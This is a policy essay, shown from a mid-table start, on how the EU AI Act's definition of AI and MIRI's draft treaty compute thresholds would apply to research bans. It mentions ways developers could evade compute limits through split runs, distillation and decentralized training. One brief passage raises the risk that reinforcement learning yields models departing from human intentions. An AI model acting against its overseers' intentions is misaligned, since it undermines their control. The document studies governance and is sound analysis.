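| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Has effects on objects, data or other software | Yes, on a bank account |

The definition therefore depends on the word "infers". Engineers normally use it for running a finished model on new data. The European Commission uses it more broadly, mainly for the building of the system, when a computer derives a model or algorithm from data or encoded knowledge. The Commission relies on Recital 12, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, which contrasts AI with systems whose rules come only from people.

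On this reading, the galaxy-and-star model from the first section counts as inferring, because the computer derived the weights from labelled examples, even though an astronomer chose the formula. The Commission's example of supervised learning is a spam filter that learns from e-mails marked "spam" or "not spam", and logistic regression is a standard way to build one.

### The exclusions

In paragraphs 40 to 51 of the guidelines, the Commission describes four groups of systems that fall outside the definition. It grants that some of these systems can infer "in a narrow manner", but says they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output.

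The first exclusion is for mathematical optimization, and its examples are mostly systems that use machine learning to speed up an established calculation. A weather simulation solves the equations of physics on a grid. The grid is far too coarse to capture cloud microphysics, the formation of droplets and ice crystals, so a meteorologist may train a model to approximate that part and feed the results into the simulation. The Commission puts such a system outside the definition. It also excludes a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth and power, provided the system performs about as well as established methods.

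Basic data processing covers programs that follow fixed instructions, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples include searching a database for last month's buyers of a product, using an ordinary spreadsheet and calculating an average from a survey. The Commission also includes software that only describes data or tests hypotheses, such as a sales dashboard or a significance test on an opinion poll.

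Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The example here is a chess program that uses minimax, a method that assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A allows two replies, leading to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program, and move B allows two replies, leading to positions worth +1 and 0. The program scores A as −5 and B as 0, so it plays B. A real program looks many moves ahead and scores the final positions with a formula that people wrote.

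Simple prediction systems are those whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can match. The Commission's examples include always predicting a stock's historical average price, forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's, and estimating how long a customer-support request will take or how many items a shop will sell in a day. The Commission concedes that such systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because of their performance.

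### Is logistic regression in or out?

Whether the definition covers regression matters most to banks and insurers, which use it to score customers. In paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the Commission excludes systems that speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that regression itself is outside the definition, or only that tools for accelerating it are. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, interpreted the February 2025 version as excluding regression itself and predicted that the financial industry would welcome the exclusion.

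Both readings rest on confusing a statistical model with the search for its weights. Poretschkin points out that developers also build all other machine-learning models by such a search. If minimizing a loss put a system outside the definition, language models would be outside too.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights group, criticized the Commission's reasoning within days of the first version. The Commission had written that these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". Under Recital 12, however, the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing, because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) concludes that the guidelines contradict the law they interpret. The objection is sound, and paragraph 46 of the guidelines further supports it, because it reserves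 "basic data processing" for systems that do no learning at any stage, whereas a logistic regression learns its weights.

ICCL's other argument relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute faster from adjustments to its "decision making models". ICCL argues that a regression that helps decide who receives public benefits involves the second kind, so the Act covers it. This argument is less convincing because the paragraph concerns systems that adjust themselves, while a typical scorecard stays fixed once it is in use. Still, ICCL's conclusion that regression is exempt only as a tool for improving some other calculation explains the exclusion better than the Commission does. The final version of July 2025 keeps every sentence ICCL quoted.

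### Two scorecards with nearly the same accuracy

Poretschkin tries to give "infers" a technical meaning by grading systems on how far data, as opposed to people, shape the rule that turns inputs into outputs:

- Level 0: people fix the whole rule.
- Level 1: people fix the form of the rule and data set the numbers, as in plain logistic regression.
- Level 2: data choose among options that people have listed, such as which variables to include.
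- Level 3: data build the structure of the rule, as in a decision tree, which keeps splitting cases into groups.
- Level 4: data also determine the features that the rule works with, as in deep neural networks.

Level 0 is certainly outside the Act's definition, and Levels 3 and 4 are inside. Levels 1 and 2 are unclear.

Poretschkin and co-author Tabea Naeven then built two credit scorecards from the records of 150,000 borrowers, to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. Both scorecards end in a logistic regression. For one, an algorithm chose where to cut income and other variables into bands, and a second routine added variables one at a time until the gain became too small. For the other, people studied tables of default rates and chose the bands and variables themselves. The algorithm cut monthly income at values such as 3,332.5 and 4,621.5, while the people chose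 3,000 and 5,000.

The automated scorecard is at Level 3 and the manual one at Level 1, so the first is AI under the Act and the second may not be. Yet they perform almost equally well. When comparing a borrower who defaulted with one who did not, the automated scorecard rates the defaulter as riskier 85.2 percent of the time, and the manual one does so 85.0 percent of the time. The gap is slightly wider on a measure that gives more weight to the rare defaulters, where the automated scorecard gets 0.374 and the manual one 0.360.

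A bank could thus take a scorecard out of the clearly regulated category by having an employee replace the computer's cut points, with little loss of accuracy. The Commission's test for simple prediction would make matters worse because, read literally, it exempts any system that a basic statistical method can match. A neural network could therefore be exempt on an easy task and regulated on a hard one. An AI laboratory could not use the bank's method, because nobody can choose the internal features of a language model by hand. The word "infers" clearly covers frontier systems. The difficulty is that it also covers other systems.

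### Optimization on both sides of the line

In paragraph 39, the European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI. The Council had removed these methods in 2022, along with statistics. But in paragraph 42, the Commission excludes systems for improving optimization.

A lawyer can reconcile the two. An airline's scheduling program, which uses optimization to recommend a plan, could be an AI system, while a new linear-programming algorithm that only makes the program faster could be exempt. That division is reasonable for a product law, since the plan, not the algorithm, affects passengers and crews.

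If a legislature copied paragraph 42 into a ban on capabilities research to protect numerical analysts, the effect would be close to the reverse of what the drafters would want, because the paragraph would also exempt some work on training neural networks. Muon, for example, accelerates gradient descent, a traditional and well-established optimization method. Researchers have also trained small neural networks to choose the training steps of other networks, which fits the Commission's description of machine-learning models that supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies".

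### Age as evidence

The Commission suggests that long use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre" and says a system's age is irrelevant. Data Protection Report suggests, more charitably, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks nobody yet understands. This explanation has some merit for a law about products, because an insurer's customers and regulators have had decades to find the flaws in a regression.

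Research has no such record, since a result has to be new to count as research. The simplex method of 1947 would easily pass the test, but OpenAI's new strongly polynomial algorithm, which solves the same problems, would fail. A statistician who improved on logistic regression would lose the protection given to logistic regression itself. Age also does not reliably identify harmless methods, because banks were already using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s.

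### Chess and weather

The chess exclusion puts a very capable program outside the definition. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the minimax principle, and Data Protection Report describes the Commission's example as "ground-breaking and highly complex". The blog also questions why the definition excludes hand-written chess rules but includes the hand-written rules of a medical expert system.

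For someone worried about superintelligence, the more important problem is that a test of technique does not measure ability. This gap has mattered little so far, because Deep Blue could only play chess and hand-written rules have not produced a system with general ability. It would matter more if the different approach to AI that Scher and colleagues fear used search and human-written rules instead of learning from data.

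Weather forecasting raises the opposite difficulty, overbreadth. A fully learned weather model, one of the five test items, uses a neural network trained on past records instead of solving the equations of physics. The network takes a grid of temperatures, pressures and winds and calculates the grid some hours later. Feeding each result back in extends the forecast. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, works in six-hour steps.

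The Commission gives no example of a fully learned weather model. It excludes forecasts based on last week's average temperature and physics simulations with a learned component for clouds. The fully learned model is probably an AI system, because it derives its rule from data and produces predictions. A meteorologist might argue that it is also just a fast approximation of the physics, but paragraph 43 covers learned components that feed into "established physics models", and this model replaces them. The Commission does not state at what point a simulation becomes an AI system as meteorologists replace its parts with learned ones. On Poretschkin's scale the fully learned model reaches Level 4, the same as a large language model, although it can only forecast the weather.

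The five test items come out as follows.

| Test item | Under the Act's definition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Disputed | It learns from data, but the Commission appears to exclude it |
| Matrix-orthogonalization routine | Outside | It follows a fixed formula |
| Faster matrix-multiplication algorithm | Outside | It is a fixed sequence of arithmetic |
| New linear-programming algorithm | Probably outside, though a scheduling program that uses it may be inside | Paragraphs 39 and 42 conflict |
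| Machine-learned weather model | Probably inside | A neural network derives predictions from data |

The Act's definition of AI excludes the orthogonalization routine, which has made AI training cheaper, but probably includes the weather model. Lawmakers wrote the Act to protect people from the outputs of products, so this is not a flaw in the Act, but it makes the definition a poor choice for a research ban.

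### What changed in 2026

The definition is the same today. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many parts of the Act in July 2026, but in the article on definitions it only rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two terms for company size. A new annex of codes for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems does include "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The codes specify which systems each body is competent to assess. They do not define AI, but they fit paragraph 39 better than paragraph 42.

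The Omnibus also bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council say this should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban applies to putting such systems on the market and to using them, so lawmakers did not have to define a forbidden kind of image research.

Later guidance has dealt with other matters. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only which systems count as high-risk. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss, 2026) describes a companion draft on transparency.

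### Why the errors cost little in Europe

The Commission has a fair defence of its untidy line between AI and other software. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission also wants officials to assess each system on its own features rather than apply the definition mechanically. Most importantly, it expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the requirements depend mostly on what a system is for. If an official wrongly classified a weather model as AI, its owner would probably not have to do anything.

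Credit scoring is an exception. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the draft guidelines treat every AI system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, a lender that scores credit with a regression will have to meet them only if the regression counts as AI, and failure to meet them can bring fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Data Protection Report still advises companies to ask whether their use is prohibited or high-risk before asking whether the tool is AI. The use settles most cases, so the definition has to decide only the rest.

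People will still dispute which systems the AI Act covers. In November 2024 a court in Sofia sent the Court of Justice 17 questions in a dispute over unpaid phone bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025), the customer argues that the Act applies to the company's automatic calculation of fees. Another Bulgarian case, which EU Law Radar summarizes, concerns software that helped an expert write a report for a court. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that both cases were still undecided and that neither could yet succeed on the article it relied on.

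If a criminal ban on AI research used the European definition and carried prison terms like those in the Sanders bill, the way her system was used could not exempt the hospital statistician. Under case-by-case assessment, she would learn only at her trial whether her regression counted as AI. Non-binding guidance would give her little protection, because the court could agree with ICCL that the definition covers logistic regression. Given that risk, a cautious university would tell her to stop the work long before any trial.

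A legislature could reduce the danger by making the Commission's exclusions legally binding. If it exempted logistic regression by name, the statistician could use the existing method without fear. But protecting people who invent new methods would require a broader exemption, and the Commission's exclusion for mathematical optimization would also let an AI laboratory keep improving Muon.

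## Limiting the size of training runs instead of the research

Limiting the size of training runs would avoid most of the trouble the European Union had with regression and optimization. Nobody would have to decide whether the hospital statistician's model is AI, because it would be billions of times smaller than the limit. Theorems, papers and small experiments would remain unrestricted.

Developers can also apply the limit in advance, because they choose the size of a model and the amount of training data before a run starts, and those two numbers largely determine how much computation it needs. The statistician and the AI laboratory can therefore both check whether a project is legal with one multiplication. Large runs need thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. The burden would fall mainly on frontier laboratories. According to *Computing Power and the Governance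 of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), computing power makes up a large fraction of their spending, and they keep buying it because it has reliably improved their models.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they count computation in their draft treaty because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Counting the arithmetic

For a language model, the usual estimate is

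training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights and biases. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations per weight that gradient descent takes for each token. When the model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations. Finding the slopes takes about four more per weight: two to pass the error back to the previous layer, and two to work out how the loss depends on that weight.

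DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues give 3 × 10²⁴. By the same formula, fitting the three-parameter galaxy model to a billion objects a hundred times takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, which one H100 chip could finish in a few thousandths of a second.

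A rule based on scale must still specify which computations it covers. Climate or nuclear physics calculations on an exascale supercomputer, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, can reach 10²⁴ operations in under twelve days. Scher and colleagues therefore limit only training runs, which they define as any computation that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Weather services' adjoint methods also use gradients, and only the word "AI" excludes them from the definition. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad. The threshold makes this less serious, since few harmless calculations of this kind come close to it.

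### The draft treaty's limits and current law

Under the draft, anyone may carry out a training run below 10²² FLOP without oversight. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

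Existing models get a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think that nobody could stop people from using those models, but that governments could stop large modifications.

The draft also requires owners to keep any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice the rule. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit number format. If the chips achieve half of that in practice, then

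16 × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

and 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or two years. The owner of an unmonitored group could thus pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need unusual patience to reach the ceiling. The chip rule protects the limit on existing models less well. Sixteen H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone could download a powerful model and break that limit within a season.

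| Training compute (FLOP) | What begins at this level | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty: ban on further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on training | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" | 20 years |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: duties for frontier developers | 200 years |

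The EU and state laws do not ban anything at these levels. A company above the European threshold must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

The American thresholds may already be too high, even as triggers for paperwork. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported the Californian law, and since June it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

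The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on measuring computing power, especially because the figure includes training after pretraining. A reply pointed out that McCandlish was speaking of most models, so the largest ones may well have used more. The draft treaty's ceiling is also a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, and his statement doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model below that ceiling. It does show that the 10²⁶ threshold missed frontier models within about a year of California adopting it.

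### Scientific models above the ceiling

A limit on the number of operations applies to models of DNA and proteins as well as chatbots. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in genetic sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, which is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, used about 1.07 × 10²⁴. Biologists use such models to judge whether a mutation is harmful or to design new proteins. The draft would have prohibited both training runs, although ESM3 exceeded its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by about 7 percent.

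The machine-learned weather model GraphCast is near the lower threshold. Google DeepMind trained it for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion operations a second. That would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP at full speed, or about 10²² at half speed. A meteorologist repeating the work might therefore need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector.

Scher and colleagues include carve-outs for such cases. The treaty's technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe, unless a member of the executive council vetoes the exemption. An exempt project may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, and one that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is approved unless there is a reason to refuse it.

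These carve-outs would probably exempt Evo 2 and ESM3, but officials would have to judge what the models are for and whether they are safe, the kind of judgment a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. That might be difficult, since Evo 2's developers were worried enough about misuse to train it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either government could also block a rival's medical project.

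The European Commission uses a more mechanical filter to decide which models are general-purpose. A model must be trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 and GraphCast fail the output condition however much computation they use. A treaty could use the same condition, but it would miss a dangerous model that produces something else.

| Test item | Under the draft's training limits | Reason |
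|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Free | Far below 10²² FLOP |
| Matrix-orthogonalization routine | Free | Not a training run, though a large run that uses it needs approval |
| Faster matrix-multiplication algorithm | Free | Not a training run |
| New linear-programming algorithm | Free | Not a training run |
| Machine-learned weather model | Close to the approval threshold | About 10²² FLOP for GraphCast |

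Unlike the European definition, the scale limits leave all three algorithms and the regression unrestricted. The weakness of the limits is that they also allow some of the work a ban is meant to stop.

### How long a fixed ceiling would last

The draft's ceiling on computation limits ability only while a given ability takes the same amount of computation to reach. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. The estimate comes from fitting a formula to test results for 231 language models from that period. The formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its year of publication, which stands in for better methods.

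Scher and colleagues round this to three. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after t years, where

3ᵗ = 10²⁴ ÷ 10²² = 100

t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Developers could then reach today's prohibited level of ability without telling anyone, on sixteen chips, in a week. The unrounded rate gives a wait of 4.7 years. Ho and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, so the wait could be from two and a half to eight years. A treaty meant to last decades would have to lower its thresholds many times, each time covering more scientific models and smaller groups of chips.

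The calculation extends a historical average, and Ho and colleagues warn against extending such averages far. Some methods help only large models, and Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that modern techniques would let extremely small models match much larger ones. Progress was also uneven, since they estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

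Their data end in 2023, and more recent figures suggest that something has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

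This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. Ho and colleagues kept the loss fixed and asked how much less computation a developer needed to reach it. OpenAI's figures track the loss of the models the company built, which falls with extra chips and better data as well as with better methods. Nobody can work out from the published loss alone how much sooner the 4.2 years would end.

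The jump may also have a mundane explanation. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration came from this backlog, and progress will not continue at the same speed.

### Limiting the loss instead

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to support a different kind of limit. He proposes that developers agree not to go below certain levels of pretraining loss, among other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Like a compute threshold, this would not restrict theorems or small experiments. It also accounts for algorithmic progress, because a developer with a better algorithm reaches the forbidden loss sooner and has to stop. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity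 As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers loss a much better basis for a limit than computation.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes a limit on pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but sees three drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is trained on tasks using rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model but scores 137 on a general measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

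Kaplan thinks developers could also game the number by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a related objection from Anthropic that laboratories could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods. A ceiling on computation has the same defect because it doesn't restrict that search either.

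### Ability that the count leaves out

The draft sets its limits for each training run. Its articles on definitions and training don't add successive runs together, so a developer might stop just short of 10²² FLOP, save the weights and call further training a new run. Drafters can easily fix this by counting the runs together. California's law adds later fine-tuning to the original total, and the recitals of the EU's AI Act combine pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

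The computation behind distillation is harder to count. A developer has a large "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a smaller "student" on the answers. Because the student learns from worked examples instead of raw text, it can acquire some of the teacher's ability with far less computation than the teacher needed. Even the EU's method leaves out the computation used to train the teacher and counts only what was used to produce the examples. Dozens of models above the draft's ceiling already exist and could serve as teachers.

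A model can also become more useful after training has ended, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or by producing a hundred answers and picking the best. This inference-time computation changes no weights, so it does not count toward a training limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time developers began using more inference-time computation. But developers also expanded reinforcement learning in the same few months, and that does count as training under the draft. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allowed five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. AlphaEvolve also searches for better code by running existing models, so a training limit would not have restricted it.

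In decentralized training, groups of chips at different sites each train a copy of the same model and exchange their changes only occasionally over the internet. A group of sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but twenty-four such groups would take a month if they lost no efficiency, and the chips would cost about $12 million in total. The draft forbids this, because it treats chips networked to work together as a single group. But to enforce the rule, inspectors would have to discover that two dozen small computer rooms were cooperating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that governments may want to prohibit research on decentralized methods altogether.

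In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues from gaps like these that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using them alongside other measures of risk.

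In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter for selecting models for closer examination. They would not base a developer's obligations on a threshold alone. They agree that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk, but it broadly tracks ability, developers can measure it before they build anything, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler know of no other measure that does as well on all three counts.

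Hooker is right that a fixed number becomes outdated, as Anthropic's disclosure about 10²⁶ confirms. Heim and Koessler's answer still works well for the draft's approval threshold, where an error means some weeks of paperwork for a meteorologist. It does not work for the ban at 10²⁴, where the size of a training run alone determines whether it is prohibited, unless an official grants an exemption.

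### How much computation a discovery needs

If finding better algorithms took enormous training runs, a ceiling on those runs would also stop the search, without any restriction on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested that premise. Barnett, who is also one of the treaty's drafters, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, he went to the paper that introduced it, added up the computation for all the models in its experiments, and noted how many chips the researchers had used.

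The last column of the table applies the draft's assumed speed for sixteen H100s.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the original paper | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 9 minutes |
| AdamW (2018) | Choosing training steps | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 19 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of the network | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 42 minutes |
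| FlashAttention (2022) | Faster attention on GPUs | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours |

The most important of these, the transformer, used 1/250 of the computation at which the draft's oversight begins. Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would a cap on total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they perform the same mathematics in a more efficient order, which can be proven without a full training run, though some of the nine needed many chips at once. Barnett concludes that caps on computation are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically by themselves.

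The draft's limits are looser than the caps he tested. They allow sixteen unmonitored H100s and apply to single runs, not to a researcher's total, so more than half of the innovations would probably not have needed approval.

Barnett's figures are biased in both directions. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and often someone else later proves that a method works at full size, so the true totals were higher. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit their computing, and under a cap they would run smaller tests and give up sooner on bad ideas. Barnett also left out reinforcement learning and could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

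The computation used to develop a new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10²⁴ FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap would then hinder far more research than it would have in the past, unless researchers adapt.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect a ceiling on the size of training runs to be more effective. They looked for the sources of the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had measured over the period. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. At this scale, all the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for the ones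 they had not tested still left the total under a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, which became standard after 2022, adds a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that they could reconstruct.

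Small models may therefore not get most of the gains, so the 4.2 years could be too pessimistic for a ceiling, especially for training on home computers. A ceiling that confines researchers to small experiments might also lead them to overlook the best ideas, because a method that greatly improves large models can look mediocre or even harmful in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing power could substantially slow the discovery of better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses their result to argue that even if AI systems doing the research suddenly found much better algorithms, advances would be limited until developers had the computing power to exploit them.

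The figure of 352 is extrapolated a long way from very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change it substantially. They did not run experiments on data selection, and their study stops at 2023. They also leave out the shift to models that reason at length before answering. By an estimate they cite, that shift was equivalent to using up to ten times as much computation in pretraining.

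Even if their numbers are right, the draft's threshold would not have kept researchers from discovering the transformer's advantage. They estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale used in 2017, when leading models used far less than 10²² FLOP. To prevent researchers from finding an advantage that large, a government would have to restrict experiments that a university department can run on a few machines.

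Barnett measured the compute needed to introduce an idea, and Gundlach and colleagues measured the scale at which the idea becomes useful, so both can be right. The history of Muon fits both findings. The largest of Moonshot AI's first comparisons between Muon and AdamW took about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the experiments behind Polar Express took less. The draft would have allowed all of these without approval. Comparing the two optimizers on Moonlight took about 2 × 10²² FLOP per model, enough to need approval. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft would have banned.

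Barnett's evidence suggests that if small-scale research is left free, new methods will keep appearing, and anyone who later broke the treaty could use all of them at once. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that fewer of those methods would be important, and that nobody could be sure which until someone ran a large test. Neither finding supports relying on the ceiling alone for decades. Scher takes both into account and still wants research restrictions, but he admits that experiments on the scale of eight H100s are effectively undetectable. A ban on such experiments would have to rely on informants, interviews and searches, because chip counts would not reveal them.

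## A draft treaty's clause on restricted research

If inspectors cannot find small experiments by counting chips, a law against those experiments has to describe them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted such a description twice, both times as Article VIII of a proposed treaty. The earlier version is part of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they offer the text as an illustration. The later version is part of the agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Both treaties set the same limits on training compute, but the later clause on research is much narrower.

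### From any improvement to a "material" one

Article VIII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts any improvement, however small, to the methods used to create frontier models if it would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Article II gives an open-ended list of these methods, which includes network architectures, optimizers, ways of splitting text into tokens, the selection and generation of data, ways of spreading work over many chips, and training algorithms. It excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting (the wording of the instructions that a user gives to a finished model).

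In November the drafters revised the clause to restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance" with the agreement. They also added an exception for research on specific applications.

| Subject | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any gain in capability or efficiency | Methods for general-purpose systems that "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
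| Training spread over many sites | All such methods, and any method suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, or that someone has tuned to evade the compute limits |
| AI that does not use machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward ASI |
| Making AI-relevant chips | All advances | All advances |
| Designing AI chips | Faster or more efficient designs | Faster or more efficient designs |
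| Specific applications, such as drug discovery | No exception | Permitted and encouraged, unless the work advances general cognitive capabilities |

The two lines on chips, which the drafters left unchanged, fit badly under the new opening. A judge could decide that the clause covers work on chips only if it also advances materially toward ASI. Or she could treat the listed items as examples that automatically meet that test, in which case any advance in making "AI-relevant" chips is restricted. Factories use some of the same processes for AI chips and smartphone chips, as Scher and colleagues mention elsewhere, so under the second reading an engineer who found a better way to etch phone chips could be doing restricted research.

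### The test items under both drafts

| Test item | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Outside | Outside |
| Matrix-orthogonalization routine | Inside, now that developers use Muon | Probably outside, because the gain is small |
| Faster matrix-multiplication algorithm | Inside if it saves any training time | Outside unless the saving is dramatic |
| New linear-programming algorithm | Unclear | Outside |
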